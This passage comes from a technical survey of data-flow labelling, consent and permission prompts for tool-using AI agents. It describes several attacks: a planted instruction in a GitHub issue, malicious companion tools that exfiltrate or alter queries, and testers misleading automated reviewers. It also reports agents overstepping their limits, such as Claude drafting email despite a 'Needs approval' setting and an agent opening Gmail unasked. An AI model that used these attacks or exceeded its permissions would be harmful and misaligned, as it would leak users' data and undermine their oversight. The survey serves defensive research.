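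Ntousakis evaluates SAMOS on one case, the GitHub attack. The agent lists the public issues, which makes the session "low", and an instruction planted in a stranger's issue then tells it to open a private repository. SAMOS blocks that read, whereas FIDES would block only the later attempt to publish the contents. Blocking the read is safe but stricter than necessary, since an owner may want to use private code to fix a public bug. SAMOS has no integrity labels, so it cannot distinguish the stranger's issue from one the owner wrote.

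The example also shows that tools can be hard to label. The same GitHub tool reads files from both public and private repositories, so no single label fits it. Ntousakis suggests that the tool could report the right label with each result, or that developers could split it in two. The first solution brings back the data labels that SAMOS was meant to avoid, and the second relies on the model to choose the right tool. The thesis shows that a gateway could stop this attack. It also states that SAMOS preserves the original functionality, but it gives no figures for completed tasks, wrongly blocked calls or delay.

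### Tools that launder or harvest data

SAMOS assumes that tools behave correctly, and labels in MCP metadata are only as reliable as the server that sends them. A tool launders data if it takes in private text and returns it with a public label. This can happen by accident, for example if the developer of a translation tool forgets to copy the label from the original to the translation. Integrity labels can be lost in the same way. In Agent Framework, a developer can declare that everything a tool returns is trusted, and the declaration overrides the labels on the tool's inputs. If a developer does this for a summarising tool, a stranger's instructions can end up in a summary that is labelled trusted.

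In the plain loop, laundering text that the model has already read achieves little, because the context label never becomes less strict. The danger is greater if the private text is in a variable with its own label, or if a tool saves it and returns it in a later session. A client can guard against this by joining the arguments' labels to the label the tool reports, as the formal loop does. This does not help with private data that the tool fetched itself, but an administrator could set a minimum label for each server, such as "private" for everything from the payroll system.

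A malicious tool can also steal data from the arguments it receives. *Les Dissonances* (Li, Cui and colleagues, NDSS security conference, February 2026) studied malicious tools that get agents to call them alongside legitimate ones. Models choose tools by reading their descriptions, so the attacker writes a description that makes the malicious tool sound necessary. For example, a real YouTube search tool expects its input as a comma-separated list. The researchers built a "preprocessor" described as a way to prepare this list. Agents called it just before the real search, and the preprocessor sent the query to the attacker's server. The server could also change the query, so that a search for a political candidate became a search for a scandal about that candidate.

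The researchers then built a scanner, Chord, which creates a malicious companion for a given tool and tests whether agents fall for it. They ran it on 66 real tools from LangChain and Llama-Index, two popular toolkits for building agents:

| Result | Share | Approximate number of tools |
|---|---|---|
| A malicious tool could insert itself before or after the real one | at least 75% of 66 | 50 |
| It could then collect data from the task | 72% of those | 36 |
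| It could then alter the results | 68% of those | 34 |

The 66 tools were the targets of the attacks, and the study is not evidence that any of them are malicious. The figures apply only if the agent's developer has already installed the attacker's tool. That is plausible, because developers often install tools in bundles and some marketplaces don't review submissions. A review can also miss the attack, because a tool can load its description from the attacker's server, where the attacker can change it after the review. Li and colleagues found that several existing defences did not stop these attacks.

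Labels could limit the theft if the policy treats the preprocessor as an outside recipient, because the engine would then block any argument containing data labelled private. But if the client relies on the tool's own hints, the attacker can describe the tool as read-only and closed, and Microsoft's suggested rule would always allow it. The administrator therefore has to decide what an unfamiliar tool may receive, without relying on its maker's description.

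Even a strict policy would miss some of the details the researchers collected, such as names, home addresses and medical searches. A user may have typed them into the request, which is labeled public by default. A designer could label requests private instead, but then the agent would need permission for an ordinary web search.

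## When should the system ask before sending data?

A label check can find that a call would send private data to someone outside its list of readers, but it cannot tell whether the user wants that. A designer therefore has to decide which calls are worth an interruption. There are four basic rules:

1. Ask before every tool call.
2. Never ask.
3. Ask only when the label check fails.
4. Ask only when the system cannot predict the user's answer.

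A rule for when to ask can fail in two ways: the system may ask about a call that discloses nothing private or that the user has already authorised, or it may send private data, without asking, to someone the user has not agreed to share it with. Asking before every call prevents the second error but produces the most needless questions, and people who get too many start to approve without thinking.

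A system that never asks the user can handle private data in two ways. It can let the model decide what to send, but *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents in Realistic Scenarios* (2026) found that agents sometimes disclosed sensitive information when a user pressed for it or the situation was subtle. It can also hide all private data from the model, which stops leaks but prevents the agent from doing tasks that require the data, such as buying a ticket with a card number.

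### How RTBAS decides

In the plain labelled loop, asking when the label check fails would mean asking constantly, because one payslip makes every later call look private. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RTBAS*, describe a system that narrows the label first:

1. The program divides the conversation into regions, such as a message or one field of a tool result. Each region has a confidentiality label and an integrity label.
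2. Before the model writes anything, a screener picks the regions that matter for the next step.
3. The program joins the labels of those regions.
4. It masks every region whose label may not flow to the joined label. Other regions stay visible even if the screener did not pick them, because they cannot make the label stricter.
5. The model writes its next tool call from the masked conversation.
6. The policy engine compares the joined label with the limit for that tool. If the label is too strict, the program asks the user, and it skips the call if the user refuses.
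7. The tool's result gets the join of its own label and the label from step 3.

Suppose Alex's agent has read the payslip and Alex asks for tomorrow's weather. The screener picks only the request, so the program masks the payslip and runs the search without asking Alex. If Alex then asks the agent to send the net pay to a mortgage broker, the screener picks the payslip too. Only Alex may read the payslip, so the program asks Alex before sending anything.

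Zhong and colleagues built two screeners. One is a second language model, the judge, which reads the conversation in numbered regions and lists those it classifies as necessary. The other requires the agent's model to draft its next step first. A small open model then measures how much attention connects the draft to each region, and a small neural network turns each region's measurements into a yes or no. This second screener was right 81% of the time on test data.

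The model writes the call only after the masking, as it does when answering again from fewer documents, so a screener mistake reduces usefulness but not secrecy. If the screener misses a private region that the call needs, the task may fail, but the model cannot copy text it never saw. If the screener selects too much, the label becomes too strict and the user gets an unnecessary question. A planted instruction that misleads the judge can cause the same two problems, but it cannot get private text past the check.

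RTBAS has the same gap as that method, because the choice of regions can reveal roughly whether a private document was relevant. Its protection also depends on the original labels, and it treats unlabelled regions as trusted and public.

On AgentDojo's banking tasks, screening also roughly doubled the time and cost per task. The time rose from 4.4 seconds to 8.7 with the attention screener and 9.7 with the judge, and the cost rose from about 1.5 US cents to around 3.

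### The test on 37 tasks

To measure needless and missed questions, Zhong and colleagues wrote 37 tasks for three simulated services: the payment app Venmo, a flight-booking site and Amazon. Each task starts with an earlier conversation that may already contain private data. The researchers decided by hand which tool calls should need the user's confirmation. They report percentages, which correspond to these numbers of tasks:

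| Rule | Needless questions | Missed questions |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask, and mask all private data | 0 (0%) | 19 (51%) |
| Ask every time | 11 (30%) | 0 (0%) |
| RTBAS with the judge | 3 (8%) | 4 (11%) |
| RTBAS with the attention screener | 6 (16%) | 4 (11%) |

The paper's definitions of its two error rates are swapped, but its discussion of the results makes clear which is which. A missed question in this table means that the program silently masked data the task needed, when it should have asked the user whether to send it. It does not mean that data leaked. On the flight-booking tasks, the rule of never asking missed 7 of 12 questions, and RTBAS with the judge missed one.

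The number of completed tasks depends on how the user answers. If the user refuses every request, asking every time completes no tasks, while RTBAS completes 40% with the judge and 43% with the attention screener. If the user allows every request, asking every time completes 91%. Never asking completes 35% either way. The paper reports that RTBAS completes 83% with the judge and 75% with the attention screener when the user allows everything, but these figures seem to cover only the 12 Venmo tasks. They match 10 and 9 tasks out of 12, and the same sentence in the paper gives 83% for asking every time, rather than 91%.

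RTBAS clearly asks fewer needless questions than a rule of asking every time. The exact rates are less certain, because a single task changes them by almost three percentage points and the researchers wrote the tasks. They also counted a question as necessary whenever the agent was about to send private data, even if the user had just asked it to buy something with a credit card. That user would probably find the question needless, so the 8% rate of needless questions is likely too low for a real product.

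The system can also ask about the wrong data. RTBAS identified exactly the right categories of private data for about 70% of tool calls when it used the judge, and for 57% when it used the attention screener. If the system asks for approval to book a flight and wrongly lists a social security number alongside the card number, a sensible user will refuse a harmless call.

### Predicting the answer

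If the system could predict what the user would say, it could skip many of these questions. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied how predictable people's answers are in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*. They asked 205 people in the United States to train an imaginary personal assistant. Each participant answered 20 questions about sharing data with tools such as a calendar, a bank or a travel service. For each piece of data, they could choose "always share" or "never share", or answer yes or no for this occasion and be asked again next time. In five of the questions, the assistant also requested data that the tool did not need.

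The setting had a large effect on participants' willingness to share data. They chose "always share" 56% of the time for entertainment, 36% for travel and 22% for finance. Within each setting, their choices also depended on the kind of data. Participants withheld passport information 54% of the time, even though the tool needed it in many of those cases. Older people and those less familiar with AI gave fewer permanent permissions. Participants also became more cautious when the assistant requested data it did not need.

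Nearly all participants (97%) shared unnecessary data at least once. When they wrongly believed that a tool needed a piece of data, they shared it 78% of the time. When they correctly saw that it was unnecessary, they still shared it 38% of the time. A predictor trained on such answers will also learn to share unnecessary data.

The predictor combines two methods. The first gives o3-mini, a language model that is now old, the person's age group, education, gender, attitudes to AI and privacy, and earlier decisions. The model returns a yes or no with a confidence score. The second is collaborative filtering, the technique behind many shopping recommendations, which matches people with similar past answers on the assumption that they will keep agreeing. The predictor adds the most confident suggestions from collaborative filtering to the language model's prompt.

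Wu and colleagues tested the predictor on 7,563 decisions that it had not seen:

| Setting | Share of requests it answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer every request | 100% | 85.1% |
| Answer only when confident | 25.9% | 94.4% |

In the confident setting, the user still answers about three quarters of the requests, and roughly one in 18 of the automatic answers is wrong. When the predictor handled every request, it approved 15% of those that people had refused, causing about 350 leaks that the user was never asked about.

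The 85% is less impressive given that always predicting yes would have scored about 69%. The predictor scored only 67% without any earlier decisions from the person. The test also left out every answer that came with a request to be asked again, and these made up more than half of the answers about data that the tools needed.

Newer models still need a person's past decisions to predict new ones accurately. Flemings and Annavaram (2026), in *PRIVACYSIM*, gave nine models descriptions of 1,000 real people from five studies, including this one, and asked them to predict each person's answers without any of that person's earlier answers. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 40.4% right, about four points more than with no information about the person. Larger models and longer reasoning barely helped. Most of the questions had four or five possible answers, so the score is not comparable with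 the 85% figure. Fawaz, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions*, report up to 87% accuracy with short profiles written from people's past privacy decisions.

### Is a predicted yes consent?

A designer could treat the choice between asking and predicting as a matter of costs. Let q be the probability that the user would refuse, H the harm if the data goes out anyway, and C the cost of interrupting the user. A question is worthwhile if

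```
q × H > C
```

About 7% of the predictor's yes answers were wrong. At that rate, asking users before sharing their taste in films may not be worth the interruption, but asking before sharing a passport number is. Setting the threshold for when to ask is much harder in practice. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop of 30 experts, calls it an open question.

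In the formula, consent is useful only because it avoids unwanted disclosures. *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) also describes consent as a way for people to set boundaries and control access to their information. When a system predicts what users would decide, they have not yet made a decision, and they cannot limit or withdraw a permission if they don't know the system has assumed it. They may also have a new reason to refuse, and Jenkins and colleagues note that the same authorisation can differ in significance from one day to the next. The objection is stronger for collaborative filtering, which predicts one person's consent partly from evidence about other people.

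Flemings, Fawaz and colleagues (2025), in *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment*, offer a partial answer. Their system, ARIEL, infers a yes only if it follows from something the user has already approved. If a user let a bank have their full social security number to open an account, ARIEL infers that the same bank may have part of the number for the same purpose. It works like this:

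1. The program looks for earlier requests that differ from the new one in at most one respect, such as the kind of data or the recipient.
2. A language model places the two differing values on a ladder, for example from least to most sensitive.
3. An earlier yes carries over if the new request is no more sensitive, or its recipient no less trusted. An earlier no carries over in the opposite direction.
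4. If several earlier decisions apply, the majority wins. If none apply or there is a tie, the program asks the user.

In the best case, this cut the error in the system's decisions to share by about 41% compared with a language model that saw the same earlier decisions and could also decline to answer. The comparison excludes requests on which a system did not decide. Users can trace each automatic approval to a decision they remember making, which makes the approval easier to correct.

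The ladders are the weak point, because people do not trust others in a single fixed order. A student may let a friend see a poor grade but not want their parents to see it. If the model ranks parents as more trusted than friends, ARIEL would send the grade to the parents too. The majority vote is also risky, because two earlier approvals can override one refusal. Flemings and colleagues mention that the program could ask the user when earlier decisions conflict, which would be a better default.

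The objection does not apply to permissions that users set themselves. If Alex tells the agent to always share free calendar times with the dentist's office, Alex has consented to that flow in advance. A predictor can suggest such a rule after Alex has approved the same flow several times. It can also withhold data automatically when it expects the user to refuse, provided that it tells the user, because a wrong guess then makes the agent somewhat less useful but discloses nothing. The system should release data based on a predicted approval only if the user has chosen to delegate such decisions and a mistake would do little harm.

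### What should trigger a question

The student's grade shows why a general measure of trust or sensitivity is not enough. In Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on the norms of its setting. The theory describes each flow by five elements: the sender, the recipient, the data subject, the kind of information, and the terms on which the information passes. *Crowdsourced, Actionable and Verifiable Contextual Informational Norms* (2016) gives the example of a patient who tells a doctor about a health problem and expects confidentiality. Between friends, the same information might come with the expectation that the other will share their own troubles in return. According to *Privacy Conductor* (2026), a flow is appropriate only if all five elements fit the norms of the setting.

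A confidentiality label lists who may read a piece of data, but it leaves out other factors that a system needs to consider when deciding whether to ask the user, such as why the agent is sending the data. For example, if the label on a user's passport number lists an airline as a permitted reader, the label check will let the agent send the airline the number for a newsletter subscription as well as for an international booking.

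A company receiving the data needs less checking if the user chose it than if the agent found it. The recipient's role matters as well as its name, because a norm that lets a clinic see a diagnosis does not extend to the clinic's payment processor. *ToolMinimize* (2026) points out that when an agent hands work to a second agent, the user has agreed only to the first agent's practices.

**The kind of data.** *AirGapAgent* (2024) describes an agent that may give out a name or phone number but should refuse to disclose health conditions beyond allergies and dietary restrictions. Checking each field separately can miss a disclosure, because a recipient may infer a fact that the message leaves out. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) lists such inference as one of three typical failures, along with sending too much detail and reaching too wide an audience.

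If the task does not need a piece of data, the agent should leave it out without asking. A field marked "required" is only weak evidence that the task needs the data, because the tool's maker decides which fields to require.

The system doesn't need to ask if the user has already named both the data and the recipient, because an instruction to send a particular document to a particular person is itself consent. Microsoft's policy for Teams messages is weak because it treats a trusted context as enough. The program should check the user's own words, since a planted instruction or the model's summary could contain a false claim that the user had agreed.

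Whether the system should ask depends partly on whether anyone can repair a mistake. Contextual integrity does not cover this, because it judges whether a flow is appropriate, not how much harm a wrong one would do. Disclosing a diagnosis to a stranger cannot be undone, whereas a bank can quickly replace a card number. In an example from Jenkins and colleagues, an agent gives a user's address to one restaurant, fails to get a table and tries another, but the first restaurant still has the address.

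Some experimental evidence supports basing this decision on where a value came from, whether the task needs it and whether the recipient should have it. *ArguShield* (Fu and Fu, 2026) describes a program that uses these factors to decide whether to send each value in a drafted tool call, ask about it or leave it out. In 120 invented travel, shopping and healthcare tasks, the program reduced the rate of unauthorised silent disclosure from 84% to 9% for everyday tasks and from 76% to 6% for tasks with stricter limits. On 123 tasks from AgentDAM, an independent benchmark, the rate fell from 75% to 13%.

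Silent disclosures rose most when Fu and Fu turned off the check on the recipient, and they also rose sharply without the check on the source. Turning off the check on the task's needs hardly changed silent disclosures, but the program asked more questions. This suggests that the recipient and source checks do most to prevent leaks, while the third mainly prevents needless questions.

The program still asked too often. About 97% of the tasks succeeded when a simulated user approved everything, and 93% succeeded when the user refused everything. So most tasks did not depend on the values it asked about, and it could probably have left many of those values out. Of its remaining mistakes, 39% were needless questions, 43% were values it wrongly withheld and 18% were values it wrongly sent. A real product may do worse, because the check of what each task needed also used the benchmark's success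 criteria, which an agent would not normally have.

Some experts in the workshop doubted that contextual integrity can guide agents at all, because agents work across many settings at once and the norms for them are still forming. This objection is strongest for new kinds of exchange, such as one personal agent negotiating with another. It is weaker for airlines, clinics and shops, which have customs that most users understand. Where no clear custom exists, the agent can ask the user before sending data.

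Together, these factors suggest an order of checks for each piece of personal data in a call:

```
1  the task does not need it                      → leave it out
2  the recipient should not have it               → leave it out
3  its label allows the recipient                 → send it
4  the user's request names it and the recipient  → send it
5  a standing permission covers the data,
   the recipient and the purpose                  → send it
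6  anything else                                  → ask
```

If a mistake would be hard to repair, the program should skip line 5 unless the user gave permission for exactly this recipient and purpose. Deciding what a task needs and what a recipient should have still takes judgement, usually by a language model. When the evidence is unclear, the program should ask the user before sending the data.

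### Booking a flight

Suppose Alex writes, "Book the nine o'clock flight to Lisbon on the airline's own site and pay with my Visa card." Alex lives outside Portugal, and only Alex may read the saved card and passport numbers. The agent drafts a call that contains both numbers and a note to the airline, taken from Alex's email: "Recovering from knee surgery, prefers an aisle seat."

| Data | Does the task need it? | Did Alex name it and the recipient? | Can anyone repair a mistake? | Decision |
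|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card number | yes | yes | mostly, the bank can replace the card | send |
| Passport number | perhaps | no | only with difficulty | ask if the airline needs it |
| Knee surgery | no | no | no | leave out |

Alex has already agreed to give this airline the card number for this flight, so the agent can send it without asking again as long as the fare is the one Alex saw. The passport number is less clear, because Alex did not mention it and some airlines collect it only after the booking. The agent should first check whether the airline needs it now, then ask Alex once. It can leave out the surgery without asking, because the airline does not need to know why Alex wants an aisle seat.

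The four simple rules all do worse. Asking every time would interrupt Alex even for the flight search. Never asking would mean either sending everything or hiding the card, which would make the booking impossible. A label check alone would ask about the card even though Alex has just told the agent to use it. A predictor would struggle because people disagree so much about this kind of data. The predictor that Wu and colleagues built was right only 59% of the time on payment details and refused 87.5% of the requests for them that people would have allowed.

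Small changes to the task change the decisions. For a domestic flight that requires no passport, the agent should leave out the passport number even if the tool's description requests it, which Wu and colleagues warn a faulty or malicious travel tool could do. If the flight is sold out and the agent finds a seat through an agency, Alex's instruction no longer covers the recipient, so the agent has to ask before giving the agency the card number. It should also wait to send Alex's details until the agency has confirmed the seat, so that the agency does not end up with them if the booking fails.

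If Priya is travelling too, Alex's approval to send her passport number cannot replace her own, because she is the data subject. If she gave Alex the number for this trip, she would expect the airline to receive it, so the agent can treat it like Alex's own. If the agent found the number in an old email about another trip, it should ask Alex to check with Priya before sending it.

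## How do agents ask today, and do people's answers protect them?

Asking Alex about the passport number helps only if Alex reads the question before answering and the agent obeys the answer. Studies of permission requests give little reason to count on Alex reading the question, and current products don't guarantee that the agent will obey.

### From a wish to an enforced rule

Michael and Roesner compared 21 proposed systems, dating from 2024 to 2026, that let individual users influence what an agent may do. In each, the user expresses a wish, the system turns it into a policy, and something enforces the policy when the agent acts. Some systems use more than one approach:

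| Stage | Approaches, with the number of systems |
|---|---|
| Expressing the wish | plain language (6), fixed choices such as "always" or "never" (5), nothing to set (5), security labels (3), structured rules (2), program code (1) |
| Turning it into a policy | the user's choice is the policy (9), a model predicts the policy (7), a model translates the user's words (4), ordinary code translates the user's choice (2), no stored policy (1) |
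| Enforcing the policy | ordinary code (12), a model judges each action (3), a model writes checking code for each request (3), the user decides each time (3), other or none (3) |

Suppose Alex writes, "Only airlines may have my passport number." In a plain-language system, a model must decide which companies count as airlines, and Alex may never see the result. With structured rules, Alex has to list the airlines, which is more work but makes mistakes less likely. When the agent later drafts a booking, ordinary code compares the recipient with the list and gives the same result every time. A model that judges each call anew might accept a travel agency because a planted instruction describes it as an airline.

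Michael and Roesner looked for systems that require little of the user, define their policies formally and enforce them with ordinary code. None of the 21 systems does all three. In those with security labels, users can often label their own request but not the data or the tools, so someone who considers a shared document private may have no way to mark it as such.

Three systems ask the user to make some decisions while the agent is running. IsolateGPT and GAAP save the user's answer as a policy, which ordinary code applies to later requests. IsolateGPT treats third-party tools as possible attackers. GAAP's agent writes a program for each task, and GAAP analyses where that program would send the user's data. GAAP is also the only one of the 21 systems designed to keep private data from the company that runs the model. The third system, PRUDENTIA, which extends FIDES, doesn't save the answer,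 so if Alex lets an airline have the passport number, PRUDENTIA will ask again on the next trip. Reusing answers means fewer questions, but Michael and Roesner warn that one decision may not suit every later situation.

### Five commercial agents

In late May and early June 2026, Michael and Roesner also tried out five products from Anthropic and OpenAI:

| Agent | What the user could control | What the user could not control |
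|---|---|---|
| Claude (chatbot) | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each permission | a model sometimes approved calls marked "Needs approval" |
| Claude Cowork (desktop) | access to files, when the agent requested it | old sessions kept their access when reopened |
| ChatGPT, chat mode | each action that needs permission | no way to approve actions in advance |
| ChatGPT, agent mode | no permissions for its remote browser | the agent opened Gmail without asking |
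| Codex (coding) | approval by the user or by a model | the choice applied to every tool in the session |

The Claude result is the most troubling because Claude created an email draft without asking, even though "Needs approval" was selected. The browser's log showed that the call was marked as needing no approval. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times and told Anthropic in July. The harm was small because a draft reaches nobody until someone sends it, but a user who relies on the setting cannot know which other calls a model will make without asking.

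Anthropic has since made automatic review the default in most of its apps. Unless users choose another mode, a model now reviews the tool calls that used to prompt the user for approval. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced the change in August for new sessions of Anthropic's coding agent on most individual and team plans. An update on 22 October extended it to most Claude apps from the following week.

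### Models that approve in the user's place

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how the reviewer in Claude Code handles a call:

1. The program allows tools that cannot change anything, such as a file search, and calls that match a narrow rule the user has set. It ignores user rules so broad that they would let any code run.
2. It allows edits to files inside the current project.
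3. A second model reviews everything else. It first makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking, then reasons more carefully about the calls it has flagged.

If the reviewer blocks a call, the agent looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program asks the user.

The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results that tools return. The agent therefore cannot persuade the reviewer to approve a call, and instructions planted in a web page don't reach it. For the same reason, the reviewer cannot trace data to its source. It can see that the agent opened a private file, but without a confidentiality label it cannot recognise a sentence from that file in an outgoing message.

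In Anthropic's tests, the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls by employees. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, and 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. For example, it took "Clean up the PR" (pull request) as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic has since added rules about secrets and confidential data, and the reviewer now checks whether code is going to a public or private destination.

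OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs most actions in a sandbox, a closed-off environment with limited access to files and no network. Only actions that need to leave the sandbox require approval. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect of having an automated reviewer give that approval, using 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three, so users got three questions instead of 720.

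The reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved themselves. This shows that the reviewer rarely blocks actions users would allow, but it is weak evidence of safety because it assumes the users were right to approve them. In artificial tests, the reviewer refused 90.3% of actions that went too far and 99.3% of those caused by prompt injection. The 99.3% figure covers running an attacker's code, stealing secrets and uploading data. It drops to 90.2% if deletions and tampering are included, although many of the missed cases were minor. Trębacz and colleagues also report that testers misled the reviewer into approving commands, and caution against treating it as a guarantee.

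One outside test covers both products, though Anthropic commissioned it. The firm Trajectory Labs made 720 prompt injection attempts against each model. In Codex, the reviewer cut the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. Against Anthropic's models, the rate fell from 0.09% to zero, which is weak evidence about Anthropic's reviewer because the models resisted nearly every attack without it. OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published these results.

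### How often people approve the wrong thing

Researchers measured how people answer such requests long before agents made them. In 2012, when Android still listed an app's permissions at installation, Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues found that 17% of participants paid attention to the list. Only 3% of the Android users they surveyed could correctly answer three questions about permissions. A year later, Devdatta Akhawe and Felt analysed more than 25 million browser warnings. Chrome users clicked through 70% of warnings about insecure connections, while Firefox users clicked through only 33%. In both browsers, people ignored fewer than a quarter of the warnings about malware and phishing. The spread suggests that the design of a warning matters a great deal, although the browsers and their users differed in several ways.

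Four recent studies test how people oversee agents. Scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports that players of a browser game missed about a third of risky commands when approving or denying a coding agent's commands against the clock. The data cover 409,000 decisions in 40,000 runs. For an Anthropic coding study, a research firm hired 1,053 testers and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day in which seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers were given 12 requests each, half of which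 broke a restriction the user had set.

| Study | Share of requests that were bad | Share of bad requests people approved |
|---|---|---|
| scalex.dev, game | about 34% | about 34% |
| Anthropic, paid testers | one per session | 86% |
| Yan, people decide every action | 39% | 40% |
| Yan, people decide what a model refers to them | 70% | 46% |
| Yan, people decide what their own rules refer to them | varied | 67% |
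| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 50% | 55% |

People did worst where bad requests were rarest, and bad requests are even rarer in real work. The game also warned players to expect threats, whereas Anthropic's testers did not know what the study was measuring. But the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. Neither figure applies directly to a person about to disclose a diagnosis.

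Anthropic compared the testers with its own reviewer, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The company has an interest in that result, but bias alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Willison points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have gone through. The study tested commands on a computer, so it does not show that a model is better than a person at deciding who should see personal information.

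Attention seems to fade with repetition. The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Some of this drop may be because people who click quickly are more likely to reach 50 prompts. In ordinary use of Claude Code, people approve 97% of permission prompts. This doesn't prove they are careless, since most of the commands are probably safe. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them, so they do push back when a question seems worth their time.

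Many people eventually turn off permission prompts. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents misusing files and found that human review played a part in 105. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the command would do.

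The game suggests that leaks are harder to spot than destruction. Players missed 12% of obviously destructive commands, such as deleting the whole disk, but 35% of commands that went outside the task, such as reading stored passwords. The most-missed command was `npm run analyze`, which 65% of players approved. It runs whatever script the project has stored under the name "analyze", and in the game that script sent data to an outside server. The agent's history, shown just above the prompt, included the script. Players were also sometimes too strict, and 45% blocked a harmless command that clears old build files.

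Yan's study is closer to the everyday use of a personal agent. In one group, a model reviewed the agent's actions and referred all seven excessive ones to the user, but people approved them 46% of the time. A better detector would not have helped this group, because the model had already caught every excessive action. Some approvals may have been sensible, such as letting the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, which nearly everyone accepted. But 19 of the 44 people in the group also let the agent read private messages that the task did not require.

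A third group set its own rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. These rules blocked only 40% of the excessive actions, compared with 60% when people decided every action, although Yan had expected the rules to protect people better. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the agent was already at work. They chose "never", the only setting certain to stop a call, for 16. The groups were small, and Yan added some people to the third group later without random assignment. Still, the result is a reason not to treat "ask" as the safe setting.

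### What a request should show

People can answer better if the request contains the facts they need. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who wants an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A planted instruction makes the agent copy the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look right, and nothing in the request shows that the file contains the invoice rows the user wanted to withhold.

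They tested four versions of the request, each on 20 people:

| What the request showed | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Exact arguments, the user's original restriction and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the origin of the data and the effect of the call in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

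Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The better arrangement in the last row may have helped further, but there were so few participants that the difference from the log could be chance. Even with the best version, participants let through almost a quarter of the bad requests.

The statement in the last version said that the attachment came from raw invoice rows, which is what taint tracking records. The labels that pick out a call for review can therefore also supply the evidence for the user's decision. In Alex's case, the request might look like this:

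```
Send:             passport number X1234567
Taken from:       travel documents you saved in March
To:               the airline's booking site
You asked for:    the nine o'clock flight to Lisbon
Agent's reason:   the airline needs it to issue the ticket
Can you undo it?  no
If you approve:   this booking only
```

Ordinary code should fill in the data, its source and the recipient from the tool call and its labels, because a model's description could be wrong. Only the reason has to come from the agent, so the screen should present it as the agent's claim. The line about undoing addresses one of three things that software practitioners said they want to know in the interviews and survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026): whether an action matches their wishes, whether they can reverse it and whether they can work out afterwards what happened.

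Reading fifty requests like this, at 33 seconds each, would take about 28 minutes. Few people would spend that long every day, so detailed requests are practical only if the label check has already handled the routine calls.

The last line matters because an approval that doesn't expire becomes a standing permission. "This booking only" is a sensible default for anything sensitive. The user could approve a recurring flow for a set period or purpose, as long as the rule names the data and the recipient. An "always allow" button that covers a whole tool permits much more than the user has seen.

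### Approval for one exact call

Once Alex has approved the request, the program has to make sure that the call it runs is the one Alex saw. Otherwise the agent could show one recipient and send to another, either through a mistake or because an attacker has changed its plan. A simple safeguard uses a hash, a short fingerprint of a piece of data that changes if any part of the data changes:

```
when the user approves:
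    approved = hash(tool, arguments, file contents, recipients)

just before the call runs:
    if hash(tool, arguments, file contents, recipients) = approved:  run
    otherwise:                                                       ask again
```

The fingerprint must include the contents of any attached file. If it covered only the name report.csv, the agent could add the invoice rows after the approval. `npm run analyze` is dangerous for the same reason: the script it runs can change while the command stays the same. In a system with variables, the program has to replace each variable with its text before computing the fingerprint, since the variable's name doesn't identify its contents. For a message to a channel, the fingerprint must also include the current list of members.

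The program should also cancel each one-time approval after use, or the agent could send the same message twice. Under this scheme, even correcting a typo requires asking the user again, so some systems accept small changes. Conleash, which Yan describes, reuses an approval only within set limits on the tool and its arguments. Small changes are reasonable in the wording of a note to the airline, but the passport number and the recipient should not change.

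### Consent in data protection law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires more for consent than a click on "Allow". Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and people must be able to withdraw it as easily as they gave it. Specific consent covers a stated purpose, so agreeing to a flight booking doesn't cover marketing. Consent is freely given only if the person has a real choice, which is doubtful when an employer requires staff to use an agent. Silence doesn't count as consent, and an automatic reviewer's approval probably doesn't either because, like a predicted answer, it isn't the person's own decision.

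Not every disclosure needs consent in this sense. An airline can process a passport number without it if the booking or the law requires the number. The GDPR also exempts what individuals do for purely personal purposes, though not the companies that supply the tools. But an organisation that relies on consent must get it from the data subject, who is often not the person using the agent.

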